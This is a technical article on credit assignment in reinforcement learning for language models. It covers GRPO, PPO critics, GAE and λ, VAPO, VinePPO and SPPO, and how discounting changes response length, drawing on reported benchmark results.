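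They then trained three models on mathematics with a verifier, using a refinement of GRPO, and updated only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Their averages over six benchmarks were:

| Model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on the other 80% instead made performance much worse, so most of what the models learned seems to have come from 20% of the tokens.

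It is less clear why leaving out the rest improved the larger models, since the near-certain tokens can't have been adding much noise. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that leaving them out helps the model keep exploring different lines of reasoning. The 32B model's responses also became about 24% longer, which may explain part of the gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method also beat training on all tokens, but overall scores were so low that the researchers call this result less convincing.

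A token can have high entropy without being decisive. For example, the model may be about equally likely to write "thus" or "so" when the choice changes nothing. Entropy narrows down where the important choices could be, but training still has to use the final score to identify them.

*DeepSeekMath* provides another sign that training starts close to its target. After reinforcement learning, a majority vote over several responses was right more often, but the chance that at least one response was right did not rise. The model seems to have become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, which requires much less learning than finding new ones.

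The main evidence for human preferences comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, who argue that a response should count as one action when the reward model scores only complete responses. Their measurements on a fine-tuned Llama model agree with the entropy results. After the first token, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 had more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They conclude that the large gradient noise seen in older reinforcement learning is not much of a practical concern here, and that reducing it isn't worth biasing the estimates.

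They compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogues about being helpful and harmless, with GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges. The figures are the percentages of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference text:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, whole response as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
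| Policy gradient, each token as an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO with γ = 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| RLOO with four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The top two rows are the closest comparison between the two views of a response, and they differ by at most three points. Here the token-by-token version, with a learned baseline for each partial response, brought no benefit. The larger gap between RLOO and PPO is harder to interpret because PPO's responses in the Llama dialogue runs averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO. PPO's low score may be partly due to some other problem with the run.

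### How length changes the problem

Those preference experiments used a context of 512 tokens, and responses in the Llama dialogue runs averaged at most about 100 tokens. Outputs in current training are often far longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. Tasks in one software repair setup for agents averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

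Applied to those lengths, the toy case gives the following numbers of samples per decisive token:

| Task | Tokens | Every token a coin flip | One in five a coin flip, the rest 99.9% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | 500 | 499 | 101 |
| Competition mathematics | 23,000 | 22,999 | 4,700 |
| Software agent | 131,000 | 130,999 | 26,600 |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Some of the agent's tokens may be tool output, which the policy doesn't choose. In long responses, a model can also notice and correct its mistakes, so a single token may matter less, and the toy case becomes harder when influence is spread across tokens. Most tokens are predictable, which reduces the noise by a roughly constant factor, but the noise still grows with length.

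Zhang calls a single advantage for all tokens a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. In an agent task, if one tool call at turn 3 is wrong, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Yet the survey also credits DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning to GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, so the method evidently still works at 23,000 tokens. With long outputs, training probably needs more responses to make the same progress, and each response takes more compute to generate.

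Lowering γ would not solve this. If the first of 131,000 coin-flip tokens were decisive, the toy case would need about 10¹⁵ samples even at γ = 0.9999.

### About one bit per response

A right-or-wrong reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes this argument in a study of LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Supervised training provides more information as the text gets longer, because every token has a target, while a policy gradient learns from the advantage, which provides a roughly constant amount per response.

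The company estimated how much information the rewards supplied in one of its own training runs. At one bit per response, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each give 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that. In the experiments, LoRAs this small learned as well as full fine-tuning did. The results are consistent with the one-bit estimate, but they don't measure how much information the models absorbed. By the same count, the 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied 5.3 million bits.

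*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that ordinary text prediction provides roughly 3 bits of information per token. At that rate, supervised training on a 23,000-token solution could provide about 69,000 bits, compared with one bit from checking its answer.

A verifier's pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects researchers' comments on the one-bit estimate. Rishabh Agarwal pointed out that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a one-in-ten success. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect. Susan Zhang noted that the limit comes from scoring only the whole sequence, and that rewards for individual tokens could supply more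 information. A reward model's score can take many values, so it could also carry more than one bit, although some of its variation is noise.

The low count doesn't fully explain why training needs so many samples. In the toy case, the decisive token matches the reward in every response, while each of the others matches it half the time. After 16 responses, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other 499 tokens has matched every time. Someone who kept a tally could already name the decisive token. The policy gradient needs 499 samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal because it doesn't pick a winner. It moves all the tokens in proportion to their averages, including those that matched by luck. (A tally works here because the decisive token is always in the same position. In real text, it moves from one response to the next.)

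An essay on the blog beren.io, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), asks why reinforcement learning can improve a language model within tens or hundreds of steps when the final score provides so few bits of information. Its answer, which it labels speculative, is that those bits concern exactly what the developers want. Text prediction supplies far more information, but most of it concerns wording that doesn't affect success. A pretrained model is also close to the desired behaviour already, so a few bits can be enough. The same argument explains why game-playing programs that learned from scratch needed enormous amounts of practice.

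The second part of this answer fits the evidence on entropy, but the first needs a qualification. The score may measure only success, but the update computed from it also includes movement in directions that don't help. In the toy case, only 1/500 of the squared length of a single response's update is in the useful direction. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the signal can have high variance.

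It also claims, as support for its theory, that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, GRPO beat a method that trained only on correct responses. But Samineni and colleagues roughly matched GRPO by fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses, so learning from failures may account for much of the difference.

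Discounting multiplies the final score by a power of γ, which gives later tokens more of the credit. The idea that they deserve more is a guess made before training, and discounting adds no information to the score.

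## How a critic carries credit back, and the second decay set by λ

Unlike RLOO and GRPO, PPO has a critic, so it can give different advantages to tokens in the same response. The usual method of computing these advantages has its own setting, λ (lambda), which can make the final reward count less for tokens further from the end, even when γ = 1.

### From prediction errors to GAE

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's estimate for the text before token $t$. Once the policy has added the token, the critic makes a new estimate for the longer text. The change between the two, plus any reward, is the prediction error:

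$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With an exact critic, this would be the token's advantage. A trained critic makes mistakes, and one way to rely on it less is to wait $k$ steps, count the rewards that actually arrive, and only then use a prediction:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \left(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l}\right) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

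The sum on the right gives the same number because it adds each intermediate prediction once and subtracts it once. A small $k$ carries over the critic's systematic errors, while a $k$ that reaches the end of the response uses the real reward, which is right on average but varies from one response to the next.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015 for control tasks, averages over all values of $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time:

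$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

The last step holds because the error $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates, $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots)$, add up to $\lambda^l$.

The final reward enters only through the last error, $\delta_T = R - V(s_T)$. For a token $d$ steps before the end, that error has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^d$. With γ = 1 and the common default λ = 0.95, the weight is 36% at 20 tokens and 0.6% at 100. A discount of 0.95 with λ = 1 would give the same weights.

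The critic can make up for this loss. With γ = 1, the same sum can take another form:

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^d R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{d} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The weights on $R$ and on the later predictions add up to 1, so GAE compares the critic's prediction before the token with a weighted average of the real reward and the critic's later predictions. For a token 100 steps from the end at λ = 0.95, the reward gets 0.6% of the weight and the later predictions get the other 99.4%.

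λ therefore does a different job from γ. Lowering γ changes the value that the critic has to predict, and with it the goal of training. Lowering λ only gives the predictions more weight relative to the reward, and if they are exact, the advantage is still right on average. The two factors multiply in the weights, where a mild discount hardly shows: with λ = 0.95, lowering γ from 1 to 0.999 shortens the effective horizon of the weights from 20 tokens to 19.6. In the objective, the same change cuts the value of a 1,000-token response by 63%.

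### A constant critic and a perfect critic

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the policy's chance of success is 50% until token 400, which determines whether the response succeeds. Here it succeeds, and the final reward is 1.

A critic that always predicts 0.5 makes no prediction error until the last token, where the error is +0.5. A perfect critic's prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1 at token 400, and that jump is its only error. With γ = 1, GAE gives these advantages:

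| Token | True advantage | Constant critic, λ = 0.95 | Constant critic, λ = 1 | Perfect critic, λ = 0.95 | Perfect critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 380 | 0 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 401 | 0 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 980 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the constant critic and λ = 0.95, only the last few dozen tokens get a meaningful training signal, even though the answer they state was determined much earlier. Setting λ = 1 gives every token the same advantage, as in GRPO.

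With the perfect critic, token 400 gets the right advantage at any λ. The tokens just before it get unearned credit when token 400 turns out well and equal blame when it turns out badly, so these errors cancel over many responses. A lower λ makes them smaller. In the toy case of 500 coin flips, a perfect critic with λ = 0.95 would reduce the number of samples from 499 to about 9.

A low λ helps when the critic is accurate and does harm otherwise. At λ = 1, the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. A bad baseline makes the policy updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

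The critic has to learn its predictions from somewhere, and in standard PPO its training target is the same blend of reward and later predictions. If each update set every prediction exactly to its target, information about the final reward would travel back about 20 tokens per update at λ = 0.95. It would need some 500 updates to reach the start of a 10,000-token response. At λ = 1 the target is the reward itself, for every token from the first update. (A real network shares weights across positions, so these numbers are only a guide.)

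### How the critic's starting point can shorten responses

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe applying PPO to long reasoning at ByteDance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of thinking before answering, then trained it on hard mathematics problems with a verifier that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used γ = 1 and no KL penalty. They kept two practices from preference-based RLHF, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

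A verifier that checks only the final answer is unlikely to favour short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. They found the strongest upward bias in the earliest tokens. They trace this bias to the critic being initialized from a reward model, which learns to score text only at the end token and tends to give less complete text lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response goes on, whether or not the response is good. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, and these errors add up in the advantages of earlier tokens.

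Their account of how this shortens responses is brief: the model comes to favour tokens from early in a response. A more specific mechanism is possible. Suppose that writing on to token 1,000 succeeds half the time and stopping at token 100 succeeds only 20% of the time. The critic's predictions climb steadily from 0 at the start to 0.5 at token 1,000, so the prediction at token 100 is 0.05. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average advantages at token 100 are:

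| Choice at token 100 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Write on | +0.01 | +0.45 |

Stopping earns the real reward immediately, and that reward exceeds the critic's low prediction. At λ = 0.95, continuing gets credit only for the rise in the critic's prediction over roughly the next 20 tokens, so training would favour stopping even though it succeeds less often. At λ = 1, continuing correctly gets more credit than stopping. On this reading, the collapse requires both a badly calibrated critic and a λ below 1.

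ByteDance's remedy, called VC-PPO, has two parts. In the first, the policy stays fixed and generates responses while the critic trains on their actual rewards. The critic's loss dropped quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers interpret the fast drop as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow one as it learning which tokens are promising. After this pretraining, the length collapse no longer occurred. After 100 steps of the reinforcement learning that followed, the model scored 20.6 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 steps, and 25.1 with 150.

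The second part uses one λ for the critic's training target and another for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues set λ = 1 for the critic because a single score of +1 or −1 has limited variance, whereas robots collect rewards at every step, which makes their returns noisy. They keep λ at 0.95 for the policy because policy updates seem more sensitive to noise, and a lower λ reduces noise by giving less weight to distant prediction errors.

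They also argue that the policy can use an arbitrary value function without additional bias, which looks too strong. Their derivation removes the baseline $V(s_t)$, which cancels on average, but the later predictions remain in the blend. Errors in those predictions still bias the policy's update whenever λ is below 1.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, these were the scores on AIME, as percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

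| Method | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With the limit at about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on mathematics and GRPO scored 38.9. GRPO was slightly ahead on graduate-level science questions, and the two were almost level on programming problems.

The researchers then varied the policy's λ and left the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | Effective horizon (tokens) | AIME |
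|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | none | 29.4 |

At λ = 0.9, the reward itself reached only the last few dozen tokens, and with an uninformative critic the earlier tokens would have received no learning signal. The model still did far better than with plain PPO, so the pretrained critic probably supplied useful information about those earlier tokens.

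The row for λ = 1.0 should be read with caution because it repeats three of the four scores that the paper gives for VC-PPO without separate λ. Only the programming score differs (8.4 and 9.9). Both rows may describe one run, since setting the policy's λ to 1 makes it equal to the critic's. In that case, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 is the effect of using λ = 1 for the policy, and the paper doesn't test a fading target for the critic. The other possibility is a copying error, which would leave one of the two results unknown. The full method's scores are also closer to the λ = 0.99 row than to the row for 0.95, the stated default.

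### A recipe that works with λ = 1

Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses λ = 1 throughout, suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues report that their largest model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, almost the same as VC-PPO's 48.8. The two used the same base model but different training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero's response length grew during training and did not collapse.

In their own comparison, the training reward rose quickly with λ = 1 and levelled off at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. In a second comparison, on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, λ = 1 without a KL loss was again the most stable combination.

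The results may conflict partly because the two groups varied different things. Hu and colleagues describe a single λ, so their run at 0.95 probably changed it for both the policy and the critic, while ByteDance's sweep changed it only for the policy. Both groups trained the critic with λ = 1 in their preferred setup, and their results disagree only about the policy.

The critics also started differently. Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic was the base language model with a randomly initialized output layer, and had no separate pretraining phase. Its early mistakes could only add noise at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.95 they would have biased the policy's advantages. ByteDance's sweep used a pretrained critic, whose estimates were more useful at a lower λ.

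Batch size could matter too, because the main drawback of λ = 1 is noise. Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64 responses for each of 128 prompts and used all 8,192 for a single policy update. The PPO baseline in ByteDance's next paper split the same number of responses into mini-batches of 512. If VC-PPO did the same, the random noise in each of its updates was about four times as large as in Open-Reasoner-Zero's, and a lower λ would have helped it more.

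The two groups may also have measured different things. Yuan and colleagues justify a lower λ for the policy mainly by faster progress on a limited computing budget, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model trained for about 1,200 steps. Faster early progress does not necessarily lead to better final performance. Neither paper reports long training runs with a pretrained critic, large batches, and several values of the policy's λ, which would best separate these explanations.

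### A λ that grows with the response

A fixed λ covers a different share of each response. A horizon of 20 tokens is a fifth of a 100-token answer but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also from ByteDance, argue that a fixed λ gives noisy estimates for short responses and biased ones for long responses. They make the policy's horizon proportional to the length $l$ of the response:

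$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With their choice of α = 0.05, the horizon is always 5% of the response:

| Response length | λ | Effective horizon (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

The formula gives a negative λ below 20 tokens, but reasoning responses are rarely that short. The rule makes credit fade similarly across responses of different lengths, but the reward's direct weight at the first token of a long response is still only about $e^{-20}$, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, and most of the response still depends on the critic.

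*VAPO* combines this rule with critic pretraining, a separate λ for the critic, and four changes unrelated to λ. The team removed one change at a time and measured the average score on AIME 2024:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO with no critic | 50 |

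Removing any one of the three changes to the critic or λ lowered the score more than removing any one of the other four changes. Without the length-dependent λ, the critic-based method scored below DAPO. Three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be chance.

However, *VAPO* doesn't include a run with the policy's λ set to 1. The formula already moves λ close to 1 for long responses, so the 15-point gain may mean only that 0.95 was too low. Using a horizon proportional to response length is also a rule of thumb. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists deriving a theoretically optimal adaptive rule as future work.

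### Sampling continuations instead of training a critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does without a trained critic by using the fact that a language model can continue any partial response as often as needed. It splits each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks or punctuation. The current policy writes nine new continuations from the start of each step, and their average reward is the estimated value there. The advantage of a step is the change in this estimate from one step to the next, and all tokens in the step share it. This is GAE with λ = 0, applied to whole steps instead of tokens. The value estimates have no systematic error because an average of sampled rewards is unbiased for any number of samples.

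They tested the method with a verifier on school and competition mathematics, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. It was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The PPO baseline used γ = 1 and λ = 1, the best λ in a search from 0.95 to 1. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the 1.1B model. But the 7B model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and about two-thirds of the time, and the 1.1B model did so in a third of the time.

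The same paper measured how accurate PPO's critic was. For each reasoning step, the researchers ran 256 continuations, took the average reward as the true value, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. On competition mathematics with the 7B model, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to at most 65%, compared with 70% to 90% for the nine-sample averages.

On a harder test, choosing the best of five possible next steps, the critic did about as well as random choice for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

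Yet the critic scored well on a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. Both findings can be true because a critic can explain much of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it is poor at judging whether one step in a solution is better than another, which credit assignment requires.

The high accuracy of the nine-sample averages must come mostly from steps where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. If the true value is 0.5, the closest averages that nine right-or-wrong results can produce are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Steps with nearly certain outcomes seem to be common, since most steps in the study had little or no advantage over the one before.

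The extra text this method generates would grow roughly with the square of the response's length. If a response is ten times as long and the steps stay the same size, there are ten times as many starting points, and each continuation is about ten times as long. That growth makes the method hard to apply to solutions of 10,000 tokens. Zhang's survey also warns that feeding a partial text back into a model doesn't restore the exact internal state in which the model was generating it, and that the difference can add noise to estimates for individual tokens.

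### Critics that separate right from wrong only at the end

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, plotted a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, which ran up to about 8,000 tokens. In ten randomly chosen problems, the curves for correct and incorrect solutions typically overlapped until the last few tokens. They call this the "tail effect" and conclude that the critic assigns credit by a step's position rather than its contribution.

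The *SPPO* plots alone can't prove that the critic was wrong, because even a perfect critic's curves would overlap if a solution could still turn out right or wrong until its last lines. *VinePPO* compared predictions with sampled true values and found real errors. This makes it more plausible that the critic in *SPPO* was wrong too, but the *SPPO* plots don't include that comparison.

Their alternative is to train the critic to predict one number per prompt, the probability that the policy will solve the problem. Every token then gets the same advantage, the reward minus this probability. Unlike GRPO, the method needs only one response per prompt. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was:

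| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO with γ = λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO with eight responses | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

A much smaller critic was enough, as the 7B model averaged 58.56 with a 1.5B critic. Predicting how hard a problem is appears to be easier than following a solution token by token. Even so, the predictions were only moderately good, correlating at 0.64 with the actual success rates.

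The tail effect doesn't fully explain PPO's lower scores. At λ = 1, a critic whose predictions stay flat until the end gives nearly every token the same advantage, much as SPPO does. If its prediction then reaches the true reward, the last tokens get an advantage near zero, which is reasonable if the answer was already settled before them. Some other difference may have hurt PPO, such as its critic's learning rate, which was twice that of SPPO's critic in the published commands for the 1.5B runs.

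The tail effect would do much more damage at λ = 0.95. Credit would reach back only about 20 tokens from the point where the predictions separate, almost as if the critic were constant. ByteDance's good results with λ below 1 therefore suggest that its critic detected errors earlier than the one in *SPPO*. ByteDance's critic was part of a 32B training run and had 100 steps of pretraining in the best setting, compared with 50 warm-up steps for the PPO critics of Wang, Li and colleagues. But ByteDance didn't publish a comparison of its critic's predictions with sampled true values.

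## How discounting changes the length of responses

With discounting, a response of $T$ tokens with a final reward of $R$ is worth $\gamma^T R$, apart from a factor of $\gamma$ that all responses share. When the reward is positive, a longer response is therefore worth more than a shorter one only if its higher chance of success outweighs the extra discounting.

Suppose a model can answer a question in 500 tokens and be right 70% of the time, or in 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The longer approach is worth more if

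$$0.8\,\gamma^{1000} > 0.7\,\gamma^{500}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma^{500} > 0.875 .$$

This requires γ to be above about 0.99973. At other values, the 1,000-token approach needs the following accuracy to draw level:

| γ | Accuracy needed at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.9999 | 73.6% |
| 0.9997 | 81.3% |
| 0.999 | 115%, which is impossible |

For a given number of extra tokens, whether a longer approach has the higher expected discounted reward depends only on the ratio of the two approaches' success rates. On a hard question, 500 more tokens might raise accuracy from 10% to 20%, and the longer approach is then favored at any γ above 0.9986. On an easy question, where the same tokens raise accuracy from 89% to 99%, γ has to be above 0.99979. A fixed discount therefore shortens answers to easy questions more readily.

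Discounting also favours variable lengths. At γ = 0.999, a model that always writes 1,000 tokens keeps 37% of its reward. A model that writes 100 tokens half the time and 1,900 the other half also averages 1,000 tokens, but keeps 53% of its reward on average.

### Negative scores and shifted scores

If the reward is negative, discounting favours longer responses. At γ = 0.999, a score of −1 is worth −0.61 after 500 tokens and −0.37 after 1,000. When the expected score is negative, the model does best by writing until it reaches the length cap.

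The choice of scores for right and wrong answers therefore affects length. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the two approaches above have expected scores of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.8. The longer one now has the higher discounted score at any γ above about 0.9992. If the model is right less than half the time at every length, its expected score is negative, and discounting favors longer responses even when they are no more accurate.

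For a reward model, the problem is more awkward because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes the value of a response to

$$\gamma^T (R + c) = \gamma^T R + c\,\gamma^T .$$

When γ = 1, the extra term is the same for all responses and changes nothing. When γ is below 1, it is a bonus for short responses if $c$ is positive and for long ones if $c$ is negative. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 to a 100-token response and 0.8 to a 400-token response:

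| Constant added | Short, γ = 1 | Long, γ = 1 | Short, γ = 0.999 | Long, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.13 |

Without discounting, the long response wins by 0.3 whatever constant is added to both scores. With γ = 0.999, adding 1 to both makes the short response win. Subtracting 1 favours length so strongly that a 400-token response would tie with the short one even if its original score were only 0.33.

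OpenAI's convention was to give human-written reference texts an average score of zero. With a discount, this would have encouraged longer responses when the policy wrote worse than the references and shorter ones when it wrote better. Subtracting a baseline after discounting, as RLOO does, doesn't remove the effect, because the discounted scores already contain it.

### Discounting as a tie-breaker

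A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids these problems. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. They approximate the discounted objective for γ close to 1 as

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ is the average length of successful responses. The approximation follows from $(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1 - n\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. For γ = 0.9999, an 80% success rate and successful responses of 1,000 tokens, it gives 0.720, while the exact value is 0.724. The length of wrong responses doesn't appear because they earn nothing however long they are.

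As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks and the success rate dominates, so length matters only between policies that succeed equally often. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. A sufficiently mild discount therefore shortens successful responses without lowering accuracy.

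How mild the discounting must be depends on the alternatives. If the only choices are the 500-token and 1,000-token approaches above, γ has to exceed 0.99973 to favor the longer one. γ would have to exceed 0.999998 to favor a third approach that takes 2,000 tokens and is right 80.1% of the time over the 1,000-token approach. A language model can respond in a vast number of slightly different ways, so near-ties like this are probably common.

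The existence proof assumes a finite set of policies. The difference in value between any two of them is a polynomial in γ, so it changes sign only finitely many times, and the policies' ranking stays fixed once γ is above the last change. The paper also derives a general bound on this threshold, but the bound approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of states grows. For text, the states are all possible partial responses, so the bound is no practical help in choosing between values like 0.999 and 0.9999.

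In practice, a useful discount will probably save many tokens by giving up some very small gains in accuracy. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but the theorem describes saving tokens with no loss of accuracy.

### Training with a discounted score

The training recipe discounts the correctness reward by the number of reasoning tokens, $K$, and leaves a separate reward for correct formatting alone:

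$$R_{\text{total}} = \gamma^{K} R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} .$$

This changes the goal of training rather than how credit fades. Discounting the entire response instead lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags the verifier required or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Ayoub and colleagues also add a KL penalty against a reference model, which they periodically replace with the current policy. They warn that without this penalty, a policy can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

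GRPO may explain why such a restraint is needed. Without a discount, a question that every response answers correctly gives no learning signal. With a discount, longer correct responses score slightly lower, and GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. On questions the model always solves, the pressure to be brief is therefore strong and hardly depends on γ. For example, two correct answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether γ is 0.999 or 0.99999. If the group also contains a wrong answer and γ = 0.9999, the two correct ones get +0.79 and +0.62.

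These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and average length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 91.1 | 218 | 91.1 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 125 | 81.1 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 64.8 | 491 | 64.6 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 1,134 | 61.0 | 716 |
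| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 1,264 | 19.3 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 1,060 | 35.7 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 891 | 10.7 | 700 |

The shorter lengths are convincing because they appear for every model and test. The gains in accuracy are much less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement means it solved 1.6 more problems on average. The results on the small AMC and AIME tests also come from five evaluation seeds per model, while the GSM8K and MATH results average over three separate training runs.

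Discounted runs matched undiscounted runs in accuracy partly because of how the researchers chose γ. For each model and dataset, they tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest responses. Someone who set γ in advance might do worse. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

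The discounted runs used more responses per question where necessary, so that both methods trained on a similar number of tokens. This makes the comparison fair for a fixed token budget, but more responses also make the group average less noisy, which may have helped the discounted runs for reasons unrelated to length.

Average responses in the experiments were at most about 1,300 tokens long, far shorter than the outputs of current reasoning models. The experiments don't show whether the same method works at 20,000 tokens, where it may be harder to tell useful exploration from waste.

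### Can λ change length when γ = 1?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that PPO changes response length even without discounting. They claim that with γ = 1 and λ below 1, PPO lengthens failing responses and shortens successful ones.

Their argument starts from the value of PPO's loss, averaged over the tokens of a response. With a nearly flat critic, the last prediction error, $\delta_T$, provides most of the advantage, and its GAE weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ over the response. Averaging over $T$ tokens gives

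$$\text{loss} \approx -\frac{\delta_T}{T(1-\lambda)} .$$

With λ = 0.95 and a final error of −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer failed responses because their loss is smaller. For successful responses, the loss is negative, and it is lowest when the response is short.

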